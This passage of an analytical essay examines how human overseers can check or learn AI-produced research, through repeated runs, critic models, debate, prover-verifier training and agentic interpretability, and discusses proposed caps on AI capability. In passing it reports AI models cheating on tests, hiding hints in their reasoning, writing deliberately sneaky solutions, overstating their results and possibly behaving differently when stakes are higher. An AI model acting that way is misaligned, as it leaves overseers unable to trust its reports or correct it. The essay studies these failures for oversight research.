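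The evidence on P, the number of people who could learn a typical AI result if they had the time, is only anecdotal. Grossman's specialist had 20 or 30 potential readers, and 30 mathematicians came to Harvard, but nobody has made a count. H depends on how much working time institutions will pay these people to spend on proofs by other people or machines. Going by Bessis and Tao, the profession currently rewards this work poorly.

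Nobody seems to have measured h for any of the 2026 proofs. The dates of release and of first talks don't show how many hours anyone spent. The effect of AI teaching on h is also unknown, because the school trials measured how much better students scored after a fixed period, not how much sooner specialists reached the same understanding.

It would be easiest to investigate how much results build on one another. Lean records which theorems each theorem uses, so a researcher could measure how long the chains of theorems are in the new mathematics. This would overestimate the burden on learners, who can use many theorems without knowing their proofs. To measure h itself, researchers could give half of a group of specialists an AI tutor and ask all of them to log their hours until they could give the sort of expert talk that Tao wants. The thirteen unproved hypotheses in Rubinstein's guide would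 be a good place to start.

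## What overseers need to understand

Specialists may need hundreds of hours to learn an AI's result. How much of it an overseer has to learn depends on what she needs to know. She may want to know whether the result is true, whether it answers the question she asked, what will happen if people use it, or whether she can trust the system that produced it. She can often find out whether a result is true without learning how it works, but without that knowledge she is less likely to foresee what will happen when people use it. Even a perfect lesson about the result would tell her little about whether to trust the system.

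### One training method, four questions

Suppose an AI system proposes a new way of training other AI systems, and reports that models trained this way score higher on a coding test for the same amount of computation. A manager who doesn't understand the method has to decide whether to use it on her company's next large model.

She can still check whether the reported gain is real by having engineers train small models with the old and new methods and compare the scores. Scores vary by chance between training runs. If their standard deviation is 0.6 points, the difference between two runs has a standard error of 0.6 × √2, or about 0.85 points, which would hide a real gain of 0.3. With 200 runs of each method, the standard error falls to 0.6 × √(2/200) = 0.06, and the same gain is obvious. A LessWrong post, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, describes a competition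 that used this kind of check. AI models wrote programs to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, and each program was scored over 200 runs. But a single training run of a large model can cost many millions of dollars, so the manager would have to assume that what works for small models also works for large ones.

A real gain may still not be the kind an overseer is looking for. In the image-classifier contest, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 started from a program that went through the training images 10.5 times, which was more than it needed. Most of their improvement came from cutting this to between 9 and 9.75. That makes the program faster, but an overseer who wanted to know whether the models had come up with a new training idea would have to conclude that they mostly hadn't. To notice this, she needs a rough idea of what changed and a very clear idea of what the test measures.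 She doesn't need to be able to invent the method herself, just as people can check what the Riemann proof establishes without reading it.

The consequences of using the method are harder to find out. If it rewards models for passing tests, it may also teach them to cheat on tests they can't pass honestly, and the coding score would rise either way. Engineers could look for cheating, but only if someone thinks of it. Drug trials have the same weakness. If none of 3,000 patients taking an AI-designed drug suffers liver failure, the trial rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one in 1,000. There could still be up to 1,000 cases among a million later patients. Someone who understood how the drug works might suspect that it strains the liver and look for early signs in the blood. Learning the result helps most here, because Krenn and colleagues' practical test of understanding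 is whether someone can see a theory's consequences without working them all out.

Learning the method wouldn't tell the manager whether to trust the system that proposed it. She could understand every line and still not know whether the system had found a better method and not disclosed it. She needs evidence about the system itself, and high scores are not enough. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Sol scored a record 88.8 on a test of command-line work and that, according to OpenAI's own documentation, the model sometimes cheats.

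| What the manager needs to know | How she can find out without learning the method | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it works | Repeated training runs | Failures at a scale too expensive to repeat |
| Whether it answers her question | Reading the test and a summary of the changes | A gain that depends on a quirk of the test |
| What follows from using it | A wide range of tests, then gradual use | Harms that nobody thought to test for |
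| Whether to trust the system | The system's record and tests of its honesty | Different behaviour when more is at stake |

The claim that overseers need to be taught what AI finds is too strong if they only need to know whether a result is true. It is much more plausible if they need to understand the result's consequences, at least when mistakes would be hard to reverse.

### Is checking easier than finding?

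The usual argument for optimism is that people can recognise good work they couldn't have produced. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk he gave while leading alignment research at OpenAI, Leike (2023) argues that this holds in many fields. Sports fans can tell who is winning a match they could never play in. A programmer who has missed a bug can usually confirm it once someone points to the line and gives an input that makes the code fail. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can quickly check that 83 × 97 works.

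Leike accepts that evaluating something is not always easier than producing it. Encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than judging whether a signature is genuine. He also doubts that people have a good way of telling which economic policies are best. But chess is easy to evaluate, in his view, because anyone who knows the rules can see who won without understanding the winner's strategy. He also thinks academic research, including research on making AI safe, is easier to evaluate than to produce.

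This may be true of a flaw that someone has already found, but confirming that there are no flaws is a different task. If an AI reviewer tells the manager that a training program fails when a file is empty, she can try it with an empty file, but she has no such test to run if the reviewer reports that it found nothing wrong. To be sure, she would have to check everything, like the learner who has to see all 100 mushroom species to know that they are all safe. Similarly, a reader of a research paper can judge a suggested addition much more easily than she can judge whether an important idea is missing.

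Leike proposes giving people AI assistants that look for flaws. People first train an assistant on tasks they can judge unaided. They then use it to judge somewhat harder tasks, train a better assistant on those, and so on. He admits that it's hard to know when to trust the assistant, since it soon has to do things that people can't check directly. A system might also get better than its overseers at recognising which tasks they can't judge, and behave differently on those.

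There is some evidence that the early steps work. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to criticise code. On naturally occurring errors, people preferred its criticisms to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone and caught about as many real bugs, so human judgement still helped.

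Those researchers could tell which bugs were real. Leike's talk also describes a way to test an assistant when nobody knows the right answer. Researchers copy a real piece of AI work and add a subtle mistake to the copy. They then show each reviewer either the original or the altered version at random, with or without the assistant, and see whether the reviewer finds the mistake. They know where they put it, so they can score the reviewer even if they can't judge the rest of the work. But planted mistakes may be unlike natural ones. People tend to plant mistakes that are too easy to find, and an assistant might learn to recognise signs of tampering without understanding what is wrong.

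### Judging the work or judging the worker

An overseer who can't judge a piece of work may still be able to judge how it was produced. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls these two approaches output-focused and process-focused evaluation. To find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, you can read it carefully or ask who wrote it and how. Most people do the second, and even experts do some of both. Carlsmith thinks evidence about the process matters more as people become less able to judge the output.

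For AI, that evidence comes from studying how systems behave and from tools that examine their internal workings. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not level 3. They can train a system on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well on the harder problems, they have some reason to believe its answers at level 3.

The reason isn't very strong, because the system could have learned to give either correct answers or answers that graders like. At levels 1 and 2 these are nearly the same, so the test can't show which the system learned, but at level 3 they may differ. Carlsmith also accepts that a system deliberately hiding its aims could behave well throughout the test. Heidari and Mohseni warn that past accuracy doesn't guarantee accuracy in a new field, and this applies here even if the system is perfectly honest.

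How far an overseer has to rely on the process depends on the type of research. Carlsmith is most optimistic about work that people can judge by a number, such as a test score, and fairly optimistic about ordinary experimental science, where people have a good record of sorting right from wrong. He worries more about what he calls conceptual research, where experiments and formal proofs don't help much and people can judge an argument only by thinking about it. Engineers can measure whether the new training method raises coding scores, but whether a model trained this way would stay honest in situations nobody can stage is partly a conceptual question. The manager would have to understand an argument about the model's honesty in order to judge it.

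Breaking the work into small pieces helps only up to a point. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of average online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if each checked only a small part and could listen to AIs argue about it. He thinks research at the level of the best human experts should be considerably easier to check than research far beyond it. This is encouraging for the next few years of AI research, but less so for mathematics, where AI has already gone further than the experts.

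### Letting two AIs argue

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person judges. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than defending one, so that a judge who couldn't find the truth alone can still tell which system is right.

In a debate, one system might present an argument with 1,024 steps, one of them wrong, to a judge who doesn't have time to read it all. The opposing system identifies which half contains the mistake, then which quarter, and keeps halving until, after ten rounds, one step remains for the judge to check. She learns whether the argument fails, but almost nothing about its subject. So debate, when it works, lets people oversee a result without being taught it.

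The best-known experimental result is encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had LLMs debate questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% in a simple baseline without one. For LLM judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive helped the judges find the truth, presumably because it helped the debater with the true answer more than its opponent.

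But these judges lacked only information, since anyone allowed to read the story could have answered the questions. An overseer looking at an AI's proof or training method usually has the whole text but can't follow it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both situations, with weaker LLMs as judges. When the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, judges did better with a debate than on their own. When everyone had the same information, as in mathematics questions, the results were mixed. Judges did do better with a debate than with a single AI adviser assigned at random to argue for the right or wrong answer.

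The halving procedure also fails if the honest system can't find the mistake. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes arguments in which a dishonest debater hides an error among so many plausible steps that its opponent can tell the conclusion is wrong but can't find the faulty step. A judge who picked one of the 1,024 steps at random would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the error. The opponent can say only that there is an error somewhere, and a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument.

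### Solutions written for a weaker checker

Developers can also train a system to make its work easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this on school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a small model to tell right solutions from wrong ones, then trained a much stronger model in two roles, helpful and sneaky. In both roles, the stronger model earned rewards for solutions that the small model accepted, but the solutions had to be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky one. The researchers then trained the small model on both kinds of solution and repeated the process.

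Training a model only to get right answers had made its solutions harder to follow. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, reported that people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes judging these highly optimised solutions as judging less optimised ones. With the new training, people checked the helpful solutions more accurately as the rounds went on, even though the model had practised only on a small model. In the circuit trial, by contrast, explanations that AI judges rated highly didn't help people. The small model may have been a better stand-in for people because it had to tell right solutions from wrong ones, while those judges only rated quality.

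The method has drawbacks. The helpful model solved fewer problems than one trained purely for correctness, so developers who want solutions that are easier to check have to accept a less capable model. People also got worse at spotting the sneaky solutions as training went on, so the same procedure that trains a model to explain clearly also trains one to deceive skillfully. And it is easy to decide which solutions to reward in school mathematics, where a wrong answer is a wrong number. To apply the method to an AI's claims about the consequences of a training method, developers would need some other way to know which claims were true.

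A solution that is easy to check can still teach very little. The solutions in Kirchner and colleagues' paper are much more readable than a Lean proof, but they suit weak readers in general and are not adapted to what a particular reader already knows.

### Models that teach people about themselves

Debate and checkable solutions mostly address the manager's question of whether a result is true. Kim and colleagues are more concerned with how well people understand the system itself. Researchers usually study a model by measuring what happens inside it. Kim and colleagues propose that the model should also actively help by talking with the user, working out what she believes about it, and correcting her. They call this agentic interpretability, and they want developers to judge the model as they would a teacher, by what the user comes to understand.

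For example, the manager might believe that the system checks every number in its reports. If the system detected this mistake, it could explain that it often copies figures from earlier drafts, show her a case, and have her predict which figures in the next report are unreliable. If she predicts well, she has learned something that helps her oversee the system on any subject. She might need to learn this only once, whereas she would have to learn about each new discovery separately.

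A dishonest model would be teaching an overseer about its own honesty. Kim and colleagues concede that their approach suits cooperative models better than dangerous situations in which a model may be deceptive, and that it gives up some completeness to allow conversation. They also expect it to be difficult to evaluate, because each user's replies change what the model does next. Their paper proposes a research programme and reports no trial of whether users learn.

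Even a cooperative model may not know enough about itself to teach overseers how it works. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are from early 2025 and nobody had trained them to teach users about themselves, so newer ones could do much better. But an overseer who relied on these models' written reasoning would have misunderstood how they reached their answers.

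The manager could protect herself by comparing what the model told her with what it later does. She can check her predictions about its behaviour against what happens, so this is one of the few areas where people can measure how well something was taught without already knowing the subject. The comparison doesn't help with rare behaviour, such as what the model would do if it had an unusual amount to gain.

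### Convincing without teaching

AI systems may be better at convincing people than at teaching them. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The evidence from school trials of AI tutors is much weaker.

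These results aren't directly comparable, since nobody has had the same AI persuade and teach the same people about the same thing. Giving money to charity is also very different from approving a proof, and specialists may be harder to persuade about their own field. But AI will probably improve faster at persuasion than at teaching, because a developer can ask people whether they agree as soon as a conversation ends, while feedback on teaching is slow.

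Persuasion can be hard to detect from an overseer's record, because she will usually be right to agree with a system that is usually right. Suppose that 90 of every 100 results are correct, and that an overseer sees them with no explanation, with a persuasive one, or with one that teaches her to tell good results from bad. These figures are made up:

| Explanation | Correct results she accepts | Flawed results she accepts | Decisions she gets right |
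|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Persuasive | 90% | 70% | 84% |
| Teaches her | 80% | 20% | 80% |

With the persuasive explanation, she accepts 81 of the 90 correct results and rejects three of the ten flawed ones, so she makes 84 correct decisions. With the explanation that teaches her, she accepts only 72 of the correct results but rejects eight of the flawed ones, so she makes 80. A company that counted correct decisions would choose the persuasive explanation and let through seven flawed results instead of two. The persuasive explanation raises her acceptance rates for correct and flawed results equally, so the gap between them stays at 20 percentage points, while the explanation that teaches her widens it to 60.

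An AI's account of its own work can mislead an overseer in just this way. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI, in which AI models tried to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published, where a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The AI models ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Of the two models that had never seen the human method, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of its improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but their write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully match the human method, even though they already knew of it.

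If the human method raised a score by ten points, Sol's best attempt would raise it by one and a half. The manager wouldn't need to understand either method to find this out, because her engineers could run both. If she had only the write-up, a clear explanation might make things worse by giving her a good understanding of a method that hardly works. Epoch AI also had a human result to compare with. For a new discovery, an overseer could measure the improvement but would have no human result to help her judge whether it was big.

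The overstatements don't show that the models meant to deceive anyone. Human researchers oversell their results too, and a model trained on their papers and on people's approval could easily pick up the habit. The effect on the reader is the same either way, so overseers need the raw results as well as the explanation.

### Limits on how far AI gets ahead

If people can neither learn what AI finds nor check it adequately, developers could slow down. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed this on 30 November 2026 in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that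 the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more able. Better teaching would therefore be one way to earn a higher limit.

Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't give a first limit, name anyone to check that companies comply, or set a penalty. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh a judgment of a starting point, but a limit that can always move depends heavily on who decides when to move it.

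It also depends on how to measure capability. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had made the case for it eight days earlier as OpenAI's chief scientist, and published the company's own figures. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next,

loss = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n

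perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gave the next two pieces of text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it had chosen among four equally likely options each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Developers measure it between pretraining, when the model learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems.

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), sets out his reasons. The most important is that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score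 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, but users noticed a very large difference. He also warns that scores are hard to compare between companies, which divide text into pieces differently and train on different data. He still considers perplexity useful and wants every company to publish it.

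Kaplan also objects that companies could get around the limit. They could change their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, or they could do less pretraining and more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and 凤凰网科技 reports that the company said flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The manager's new training method carried the same danger, because the model could learn to cheat while its coding score rose.

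Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add others, including a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to avoid monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. He suggests combining these with a proposal from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that companies wait after training a new model before using their most advanced internal models to develop stronger AI. This wait would give overseers some time to learn, which a limit on capability doesn't do directly.

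The broader measures also have problems. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the evaluation group METR reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes instead limiting the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Regulators could measure this more easily than a model's abilities, but they would have to decide which work counts toward the limit. Westover and Sheffield would rather include some harmless work than leave out work that speeds up AI development. Computing power is also an imperfect guide to a model's abilities. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations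 to train, many of them far fewer.

All these measures describe the AI or the resources that go into it. But Altman and Brockman want to limit AI relative to people, and Constantin reports that their first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, so a measure of the people is needed too. Leike's planted mistakes could provide one. Before putting each new model into use, a company could add subtle errors to samples of the model's work and see how many its reviewers caught with all the help available to them. If they had caught 80% with the previous model but only 50% with the new one, the company would know that its overseers were falling behind, even if nobody could say exactly how capable the new model was.
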